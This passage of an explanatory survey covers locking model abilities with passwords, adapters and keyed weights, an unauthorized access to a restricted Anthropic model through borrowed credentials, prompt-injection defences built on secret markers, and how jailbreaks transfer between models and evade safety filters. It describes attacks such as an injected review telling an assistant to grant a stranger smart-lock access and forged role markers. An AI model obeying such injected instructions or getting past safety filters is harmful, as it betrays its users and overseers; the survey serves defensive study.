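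Putting the token back restores the hidden behaviour, so a developer could use this method to reserve a dangerous ability for trusted users. Someone who stole only the token couldn't use it on a hosted service, where customers can send text but can't insert numbers into the model. The method failed on two other traits, harassment and agreeing with users' wrong answers. An automated search using the model's weights found typed prompts that restored much of the dangerous advice on one of three models and some of it on another.

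### Checking the customer outside the model

Locket, a system designed by He and colleagues, locks a model's features without a password. They wanted to let a provider sell features such as maths or coding separately, and set four requirements. A lock must block the features a customer hasn't paid for without making the others worse. It must also withstand adversarial prompts and credential sharing, and work for many features and customers. They found that no earlier password lock met all four.

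Locket works like this:

1. For each feature, the provider trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature.
2. A customer logs in as usual, and the provider's access-control software looks up what they have paid for.
3. The software attaches the adapters for all the other features, which takes about a second.
4. The customer uses the model, which refuses the locked features.

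To make the refusals robust, the researchers repeatedly find the small change to the model's internal values that would do most to make it answer, and train the adapter to refuse despite that change. But combining several adapters made the refusals so strong that the model replied "Sorry, sorry" to everything. The researchers solved this by limiting the adapters' combined strength in each layer of the model. When the combined strength s exceeds τ·m, where m is the strength of the strongest single adapter and τ is at most 1, they multiply the combination by τ·m/s. With τ = 0.8, one model refused all requests for the locked features and lost no performance on the one left open.

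Locket reduced the score on locked features to zero for every combination of four features. By contrast, when the researchers used passwords to lock both maths and database queries on one model, it still scored 35% in maths, compared with 40% without a lock. The kinds of attack that beat the password locks succeeded against Locket at most 5% of the time. Locket's side effects were mostly small. The worst was a drop in Llama 3's maths score from 28% to 21% when the researchers locked database queries and general knowledge, which included some maths questions.

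He et al. say that Locket prevents credential sharing because it has no secret credentials. The model itself has none, but customers still log in and can share their logins. Unlike a password that unlocks the model itself, a shared login opens only the features one customer has paid for, and the provider can close that account. Locket also leaves the underlying model unlocked, so someone who stole the weights would have every feature.

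### Separate keys for separate roles

A developer can also give each group of users its own key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses three keys, for general, coding and maths requests. Khan trains the model to answer requests that come with the right key and to reply with only a block marker when there is no key. Extra software also scrambles the model's internal values just before they become words, and reverses the scrambling only for a valid key.

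On a small Llama model, the right key unlocked its role for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for 3% to 8%. Even 3% is high for an access control, because a user can rephrase the question and try again. The scrambling software cut the model's speed by about 40%. All these figures are rough because Khan kept the tests small enough to run in under an hour, with only about 20 items in each main test.

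A leaked coding key should unlock little beyond coding, but it is still a secret shared by everyone who codes. Khan recommends that a trusted service hold the keys and determine each user's role, so that users never see the keys. His design also assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling software. In normal operation, that software returns the block marker for any request without a valid key before the model writes anything, so most of the protection comes from the server.

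### Keys made from the weights

None of these locks suits an open model, because its users can delete the software that does the checking or remove a password lock with further training. El Feghali and colleagues build the lock into the arrangement of the weights. They release one set of weights, which behaves as an ordinary public model when run unchanged. A secret key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap. Swapping them affects about 5% of the weights and gives the model additional abilities.

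Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The developer then trains the private abilities into the rearranged version by changing only the 5% of weights that the key moves, while penalising any change in the public version's behaviour. Training the rearranged version at every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation.

The tests used models with 180 million and 650 million weights, tiny by current standards. The private version of the smaller model memorised all 400 invented biographies, while the public version recalled none. The larger model learned Spanish in its private version without any improvement in the public version.

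With 85% of the key's swaps correct, the model still recalled almost no biographies, and its accuracy rose only once more than 90% were correct. The researchers also trained the public version on half the biographies, and it revealed none of the others. This test was easy to pass, because knowing half of a set of random facts doesn't help anyone guess the rest. By contrast, an attacker who wanted the model to speak Spanish could train the public version on ordinary Spanish text without unlocking the hidden ability. The researchers acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof of security, and that private training leaves traces in the weights that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

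El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key to a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 270 kilobytes, small enough to email. That size is convenient for users, but it also makes the key easy to steal, and the last section's limits on outgoing data would not prevent the theft. An authorised user could also publish the rearranged weights, which anyone could then use without a key.

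*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a system that locks a whole model by setting its most influential weights to zero. The original values of those weights are the key, and authorised users restore them to make the model work. In earlier schemes of this kind, updating the model for a new task could break the lock, leaving up to 87% accuracy without the key. The developer then had to lock the model again and send out a new copy. AdaLoc updates only the weights in the key. On an image test with 100 categories, accuracy without the key stayed at 1.02%, about the same as guessing.

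After an update, authorised users need only the new key values, not a new copy of the model. But the rest of the model never changes, so a stolen old key still unlocks the old version. Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers and fairly small text models, not chatbots. Their method relies on secure hardware, such as protected processors, to store the keys, and they don't consider attacks that extract keys from that hardware, such as the memory-bus attacks described earlier.

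### When a lock's key leaks

| Lock | Who holds the key | What one leaked copy opens | How the developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Every authorised user | All the locked knowledge, for anyone who can use the model | Retrains the model |
| Removed token | The developer | The hidden behaviour, for someone who also has the weights | Trains a new token and repeats the later training |
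| Locket | Nobody; each customer has a login | That customer's features | Resets the login |
| K-OTG | A trusted service, or every user in a role | That role's abilities | Probably retrains, because the model learned the keys |
| Rearranged weights | Every authorised user | The private abilities, in every downloaded copy | Trains and releases a new model |
| AdaLoc | Authorised users, ideally in secure hardware | The version of the model that the key belongs to | Issues new values with an update; the old key still opens the old version |

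The developer of an open model would not know if someone used a leaked key on their own computer, and could not revoke the key in copies that people had already downloaded. Even if the developer released a new model with a new key, the leaked key would still unlock those copies.

A hosted service has a better chance of detecting a leaked password, since every request passes through its servers. It could look for the password in requests from accounts that aren't supposed to have it. But a service that keeps a list of approved accounts can check that list instead of giving anyone a password.

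### Vetted accounts

Some AI companies protect their models' most dangerous abilities by keeping the model on servers they control and giving only vetted customers access to a less restricted version. Each customer has separate credentials, so the company can close one account without disturbing the others or retraining the model. The remaining risk is that someone steals or borrows an approved user's credentials.

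Bloomberg reported such a case in 2026. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and offered it only to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private online group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that they guessed the model's online location using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company.

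Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, so the contractor's credentials may have given more access than necessary. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the outside vendor's systems.

The group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice and shut them out, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Such requests look much like those of a legitimate tester. A company can make stolen passwords useless by requiring a physical security key at each login. An approved user could still log in and let friends use the connection, but the company's records would show whose account it was.

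## Secret markers that tell a model which text to obey

A password trained into a model's weights separates authorised users from everyone else. Some developers also put secret text in the prompt to separate their own instructions from outside material. They need this boundary because a language model receives everything as one stretch of text, and nothing forces it to obey one part and treat the rest only as information.

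In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, and the model follows them instead of the user's. In one test case, a user asks an assistant to fetch the reviews of a laptop, and one "review" contains an instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks of this kind succeeded 99% of the time against a small Llama 3 model with no defence. The security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among threats to applications built on language models (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*).

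### Why a fixed marker is a shared secret

In the simplest defence, the application puts a start label before the outside text and an end label after it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in between. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, includes a defence of this type that uses the same few labels every time.

The end label has to be secret. An attacker who knows it can write it into his own text and put his instructions after it, so that they seem to come from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the labels are a pair of curly brackets.

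If the developer writes the label into the software, every installation uses the same one, and it becomes a shared secret. An attacker can extract it without tampering with any hardware, because the label is in the prompt and the model may repeat it in an answer. One such answer, given to any user, helps an attacker against every installation until the developer changes the label. If the software is open source, the label is public from the start.

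Chat models also have built-in markers that separate the developer's text from the user's. These markers are the same in every copy of a model, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes attacks that forge them. An application can delete exact copies of a marker from outside text, but rough imitations also work. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tried removing all quotation marks, brackets and similar characters. This lowered the accuracy of six models on ordinary tasks with one common data format from 81–85% to 68–72%.

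### FATH's tags

The usual repair is to make a new marker for each request. FATH does this with five tags:

1. The application computes the tags with HMAC, a method of making message authentication codes from a secret key. It feeds in data that changes with every request, so the tags change too. In the published examples each tag has eight characters.
2. It puts the first tag around the user's instruction and the second around the outside text.
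3. It tells the model to write its reasoning inside the third tag, its answer to the user inside the fourth, and its response to any other instruction inside the fifth. Worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do with and without an injection.
4. An ordinary program extracts the text inside the fourth tag, passes it to the user and discards the rest.

Most defences tell the model to ignore instructions in the data, while the attacker's text tells it to ignore the developer. FATH avoids this conflict by letting the model respond to both the developer's and the attacker's instructions, as long as it puts each response in the right place.

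Wang, Wu and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 model. They used 100 user instructions for each of three injected tasks: repeating a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a text. Without a defence, the strongest of five standard attacks succeeded 61–84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 60–98% on Llama 3, depending on the task. With FATH, no standard attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 or 10% on Llama 3. In a separate test with 510 cases like the smart-lock one, FATH cut the success rate to zero on both models.

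However, the answers got worse with FATH. An automated grader's scores fell from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3. The researchers call the decrease small and suspect that it comes from discarding the model's reasoning.

### From fixed to random reference tags

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, noticed that a model that obeyed an injected instruction sometimes introduced its response with a phrase such as "For the second instruction", and they built a defence on this. The application splits its input into lines, tags each line with its number, and always puts the user's instruction on line 1. The model must give the line's tag, the instruction and the response for each instruction it carries out. A program then keeps only the response tagged with line 1.

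The defence was tested on 900 reading questions whose source texts contained injected phishing links, advertisements or propaganda. On GPT-4o, five standard attacks succeeded 19% to 96% of the time without it and at most 1.2% of the time with it.

But every user of this version had the same tag for line 1. An attacker who knew the tag could ask for a response carrying it, and the program would let the response through. Chen, Li and colleagues had assumed that attackers would not know the tag, because developers seldom publish such details. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should assume that attackers will know it. The researchers accepted that the tag might leak and changed the application to pick a tag at random from a list for each interaction.

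With random tags, the standard attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on three models. These attacks did not use a known tag, so the result shows only that random tags work as well as fixed ones against an uninformed attacker. Their benefit against an informed attacker depends partly on how many tags are on the list.

### The chance of guessing a marker

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues worked out this chance for their own defence, which picks a pair of markers at random from a list of 84. If the list has m pairs and the attacker knows all of them, his one guess is right with probability 1/m. He may also succeed after a wrong guess, because the model may follow his instructions anyway. If that happens with probability q, his overall chance is

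P = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)·q

The researchers kept only markers that performed well in testing, with an average q of 5% or less. The table uses 5%.

| Markers to choose from (m) | Chance that one guess is right | Chance of a right guess in 100 attempts | Chance that one attack succeeds (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | over 99.99% | 14.5% |
| 84 | 1.2% | 70% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 2^128 (a random 128-bit value) | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | practically zero | 5.0% |

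A random 128-bit value makes guessing hopeless, but it lowers the success rate of a single attack only from 6.1% to 5%, because most successful attacks don't need the marker. The formula understates the risk of the short list, since it allows one guess per attack and a long document has room for many. Even FATH's eight-character tags, which allow about 4 billion values, are long enough for a secret that lasts one request.

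In their main test, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues ran 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models. The attack success rate was just under 2% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8% on Llama 3.3.

### Separators generated for each request

The list of 84 markers is in the project's public code, and a marker that leaks in one answer is used again in later requests. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list with markers generated for each request. Their program hashes the time, a session number and a new 128-bit random value, and puts 96 bits of the result in each marker. A leaked marker is therefore useless for the next request, like a used DUKPT key for the next payment.

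They compared the two versions on Llama 3.3 using 16 attack texts. They ran the two newest texts 100 times against each version and the others 30 times. An attack that combined odd spelling with urgent language succeeded 88% of the time against the list and 38% against fresh markers. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Freshness may not have caused the improvement on Llama. The attack texts were fixed and the model never repeated a marker in those runs, so no attacker was reusing a leaked one. The new markers are long and all built alike, which may have made them easier for the model to recognise as boundaries.

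One attack made the model repeat its marker in 47% of runs with the list and in none with fresh markers. Another openly asked for the marker and got it every time from both versions. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest checking each answer for marker-like text before sending it. With this check, the developer could also detect that someone is looking for markers.

They also recommend adding a secret key to the calculation, in case someone finds the time, session number and random value in a log. It is simpler to use a random value directly as the marker, keep it out of the logs and discard it after the request, so that the application has no long-lived secret to leak. Only the program that makes the marker needs to look for it, so there is no need to recompute it from a key.

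A single request can also last for hours, with an agent reading hundreds of pages and sending messages as it goes. If it reveals its marker in an early message, an attacker can use the marker in a page that the agent reads later. The developer can prevent this by making a new marker for each piece of outside text.

Choi and colleagues provide better evidence that secrecy itself can matter. They studied attacks that pass off false data as trusted data, for example by adding a fake button to a web page. The fake buttons worked in 60–100% of tests, depending on the model, when the attacker knew the random identifiers given to the page's buttons, but never fooled any of the six models when he didn't. In the other data format they tried, even a correct guess rarely helped him.

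### The model still has to respect the marker

A marker, like a trained-in password, is text that influences what the model writes next. The model does not check it for an exact match. Training makes it likely, but not certain, that the model will treat the marker as the developer intended.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that put random strings around the outside text but had no rules for sorting the answers. On Llama 3, the strongest standard attack succeeded against it 62–93% of the time, hardly less often than with no defence, even though the attacker did not know the strings.

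FATH did much better, but mostly because of its sorting rules. The researchers removed the rules and the secret tags in turn, then attacked GPT-3.5 with texts written by someone who knew the design. Removing the rules weakened the defense far more than removing the tags. With both in place, these attacks all failed on GPT-3.5, but roughly three in ten succeeded on Llama 3. The model's prompt contains all five tags, so an attacker who can get it to mislabel a response doesn't need to know which tag it will use. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that FATH depends on how well a model follows instructions.

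Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of marker. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues kept the same list of markers and tried five ways of explaining them to GPT-3.5. A set of attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best explanation and 95% of the time with the worst.

Other researchers use trained markers that don't rely on secrecy. Chen, Wang and colleagues add five special tokens before the prompt and adjust the tokens' internal values to make the model disregard injected instructions. They assume that the attacker knows these values but can't alter the trusted part of the prompt. On the largest of their five benchmarks, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four models. Computer-optimised attacks against the model still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 95% without the tokens. *LTBD* (October 2026) uses four trained markers to enclose the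 trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt. Such markers contain no secret that could leak, but the model may still follow injected instructions despite them.

### Planting a secret answer

Known-answer detection uses a secret word to test outside text before the model works with it. The application asks a model to repeat the word and ignore the text that follows, then adds the outside text. If the reply contains the word, the application treats the text as safe. If it doesn't, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the application rejects the text.

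Using a new word for each test prevents an attacker from learning it in advance, but he may not need to know it. The word must be in the prompt for the model to repeat it, and the attacker's text is in the same prompt, so that text can influence the test result. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural weakness in this kind of detection. Its hand-written attack reliably passed the test and still got the main model to follow the injected instruction, without access to the model's weights.

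### Keeping the system prompt secret

Many developers try to keep the whole system prompt confidential. The prompt is usually the same for every customer, which makes it a shared secret, and the model that answers those customers has a readable copy. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues describe how someone who can't get the model to recite the prompt may still work out its structure by trying different inputs and comparing the answers.

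A rule that works only while it is secret is weak, because one person who reads it can share it with everyone. Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant to approve any refund for customers who mention a certain code. The first customer to see the prompt can publish the code, and then anyone can claim a refund. If the shop's payment software checks each refund against the customer's order, reading the prompt doesn't help a customer get a refund they aren't owed.

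In its 2025 guidance on language-model applications, OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and service keys out of the prompt and enforcing permissions in software outside the model. A developer may still prefer not to publish a prompt, perhaps because competitors would copy it. If the prompt leaks, the developer can replace it on its own servers within minutes, but the new one can leak in the same way.

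## Whether identical refusals and filters fail like a shared key

Much of a chatbot's safety doesn't depend on a secret marker or prompt. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and some add a separate program, called a filter, that blocks harmful questions or answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these protections. All copies of a model or filter have the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy should work on the others, much as a key from one Hue lamp worked on every lamp of that type.

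### The same weakness in every copy

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells an image classifier for self-driving cars. A malicious buyer can experiment on his own car until he finds an altered road sign that it misreads, then put the sign where another buyer will drive past. If both cars have identical classifiers, the second car will misread the sign too. The attacker's effort follows the first section's formula for a shared key, because he does the research once and each further target takes very little extra work.

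Gmail had this problem. It used a Google model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had also published Magika with the same weights, so anyone could study Gmail's filter on their own computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) made small changes to files that caused the public copy to misidentify 90% of them. With Google's permission, they then got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though they also had to get past some simpler checks.

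In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how far jailbreaks carry over between models. They started with 75 small models that another project had pretrained, three on each of 25 text collections. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The researchers made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Because language models choose words partly at random, a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so they tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared how often it worked.

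| What two models have in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the same prompts worked best on both models. "Reliable" means a prompt worked at least nine times in ten. Some prompts fall just above this threshold on one model and just below it on another, which helps explain why even models from the same pretraining run agree only 75% of the time.

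The strongest jailbreaks carried over well even between models trained on different text. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 92% as often on a model with different training text. In this respect a jailbreak can be worse than a stolen key, which doesn't work on products with a different key. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found a similar pattern among 20 open models with up to 70 billion weights. The more alike two models' internal representations were, the more jailbreaks they shared, and no very similar pair had a low transfer rate.

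Chang and colleagues' largest models had only a billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial chatbots. The program that judged the answers also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average success rate of 53%, but a human check of those labels suggested 28%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a shared key, which is a single value that its owner chose, a jailbreak is one of many inputs that nobody chose, and the attacker doesn't extract it from anything. It works because the model learned to refuse from a limited set of examples and doesn't refuse some harmful requests that look different. The developer can't fix this by changing one value, since other jailbreaks will remain. But blocking a jailbreak causes much less disruption than revoking a shared key, because every honest user needs the key and hardly any need the jailbreak. A stricter filter may still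 refuse some innocent requests.

A stolen key also gives full access, whereas a jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally got 74% right, but only 49% under one kind of jailbreak and 32% under another. Guessing would get about 25%. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that harm the answers less.

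A company that hosts its model can also repair it in one place. Google changed Gmail's filter on its own servers, so users didn't have to do anything. A host sees the attacker's failed attempts and can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter. But an attacker can open new accounts, or practise on an open model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks carried over from open models to closed ones. However, practising on an open model doesn't show the attacker how the host's filter will respond.

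### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works consistently on most harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. It is more like a shared key than a single-question jailbreak is, because once one person discovers it, anyone who learns of it can use it across the whole field.

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop such jailbreaks. These filters are trained on artificial examples that the company generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out that the company can update the list as new threats appear. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but one participant in a public contest found a universal jailbreak.

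Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They paid testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it answered six or more questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws that answered all eight questions | Relative computing cost |
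|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The final version first runs a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a second filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests for refusal.

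Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the final version is harder to break than the third. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two high-risk flaws, and the testers found one. That flaw answered at least six of the eight questions, so it might count as universal if a jailbreak only has to answer "most questions". The clearest improvement is that the final version costs less to run.

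Paid contests may also understate what a determined attacker can do. None of the contest's testers found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers of the first design in the table estimated that the four attacks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours to find. Anyone who reads about such an attack can reuse it without repeating that work until Anthropic changes the filter.

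### Filters on phones and open models

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a short code, or hash, and compare it with the hashes of the listed images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) explains that a perceptual hash of this kind changes gradually as a picture changes, so a resized copy can still match. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

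Within weeks a developer had extracted NeuralHash from software already on Apple's devices and published instructions for doing so. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that people could defeat NeuralHash by manipulating images, and advised against installing such systems on users' devices. It also recommended restricting access to the list of hashes. That list is closer to a shared secret than NeuralHash itself is, because someone who knew a listed hash could try to make an innocent picture match it.

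As with the shared models in phone apps, an attacker can test an extracted filter in private, then use whatever defeats it against every phone with the same version. The maker can release an update, but some phones won't install it, and the attacker can extract the new version too. Earlier systems for detecting known illegal images, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, ran on servers, according to *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), so an attacker couldn't extract them from his own phone.

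Developers can't update downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but someone with the weights may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove the refusals. Jailbreaks are a greater concern for companies that build hosted products on open models, because an attacker can practise on the public copy. The attacker might also be able to work out which model a product uses. Chang and colleagues used models' responses to 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts to identify their pretraining runs among 75 candidates, and were right 98% of the time. The models they matched had all received the same kind of safety training, so a real product might be harder to recognise.

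### Giving each deployment a different filter

If identical copies fail together, a developer could make them different, much as a card issuer gives each card its own key. Zhang and colleagues tested this on classifiers for everyday objects and German traffic signs. When they trained each copy separately, 5% to 27% of the inputs that fooled one copy also fooled another, depending on the attack and the set of images. Another method, which required less computation, added a small component with different random settings to each copy. Its best version lowered the range to between 0.5% and 9% but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by one or two percentage points. The benefit shrank as attackers pooled more copies, just as subscribers who pool their keys can weaken a tracing scheme.

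Retraining helped Gmail less. When Nasr and colleagues gave the private filter different weights from the public one, attacks based on the public copy succeeded 35% of the time instead of 90%. But attackers could recover most of the lost success rate by training more models of their own.

The researchers got better results by scrambling each file with a secret key before the filter read it. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power then succeeded only about 20% of the time and had to make far more changes to each file. Google adopted this defence, which adds less than a microsecond per file. The protection fails if the key leaks, but Google can keep the key on its own servers. The maker of a filter that runs on phones could not.

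Making copies of a language model different from one another is expensive. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the safety training with the examples in a new order changes almost nothing. Repeating the pretraining helps somewhat, but 61% of reliable jailbreaks still carried over, and pretraining a commercial model again is a large expense. Another team pretrained a fairly small model, with 7 billion weights, ten times, and each run took about 15,000 GPU hours.

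A developer can replace its model with a different version whenever the current one leaks, as *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) proposes for classifiers. This resembles key rotation, and it works only if the developer notices the leak.

Another option is to put several different filters around one model, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% will get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for filters that tend to fail together:

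share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each filter alone, and ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures. 5.5% of attacks get past both filters if ρ is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models and could not show that any pair failed independently. On the main model, one filter cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the others made no clear difference. A second kind of attack got past the best filter 19% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate filter made less similar mistakes than two separate filters did, and together blocked more attacks than either did alone. But they measured this on recorded jailbreaks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers adapted to each safeguard.

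### Randomising the filter

A filter can also randomly change each input before classifying it, so that an attacker can't predict the result. The drawback is that he can submit the same input again and may get a different result, which couldn't happen with a fixed filter. If the filter blocks an input 95% of the time, twenty attempts give him a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. If the provider suspends his account after three blocked attempts, his chance is 14%, at least until he opens another account.

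*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared three randomised defences for image classifiers with fixed versions of the same defences. In two cases, the fixed version resisted attacks about as well. In the third, the fixed version classified 67% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the randomised one, but alternating between three fixed patterns was enough to match the randomised version. Most of the protection therefore came from how these defences process an image rather than from their unpredictability.

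Randomness did little to protect language models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. One safeguard made several randomly altered copies of each prompt and took a vote on the results. It reduced the attack success rate only from 74% to 65% on one model and gave no clear benefit on the other.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

Identical refusals and filters can lead to a class break, but they are not a shared secret. Who controls the copies mainly determines how closely the damage resembles that from a leaked key.

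| | Shared key | Hosted model or filter | Filter on phones | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one discovery opens | Every endpoint with the key | Every account, though often only partly | Every phone with that version | Every unmodified copy, and often similar models |
| Who can see the attacker practising | Usually nobody | The provider, unless he practises elsewhere | Nobody | Nobody |
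| How the owner repairs it | A new key at every endpoint | A change on its own servers | An update that every phone must install | A new release, which leaves old copies unchanged |
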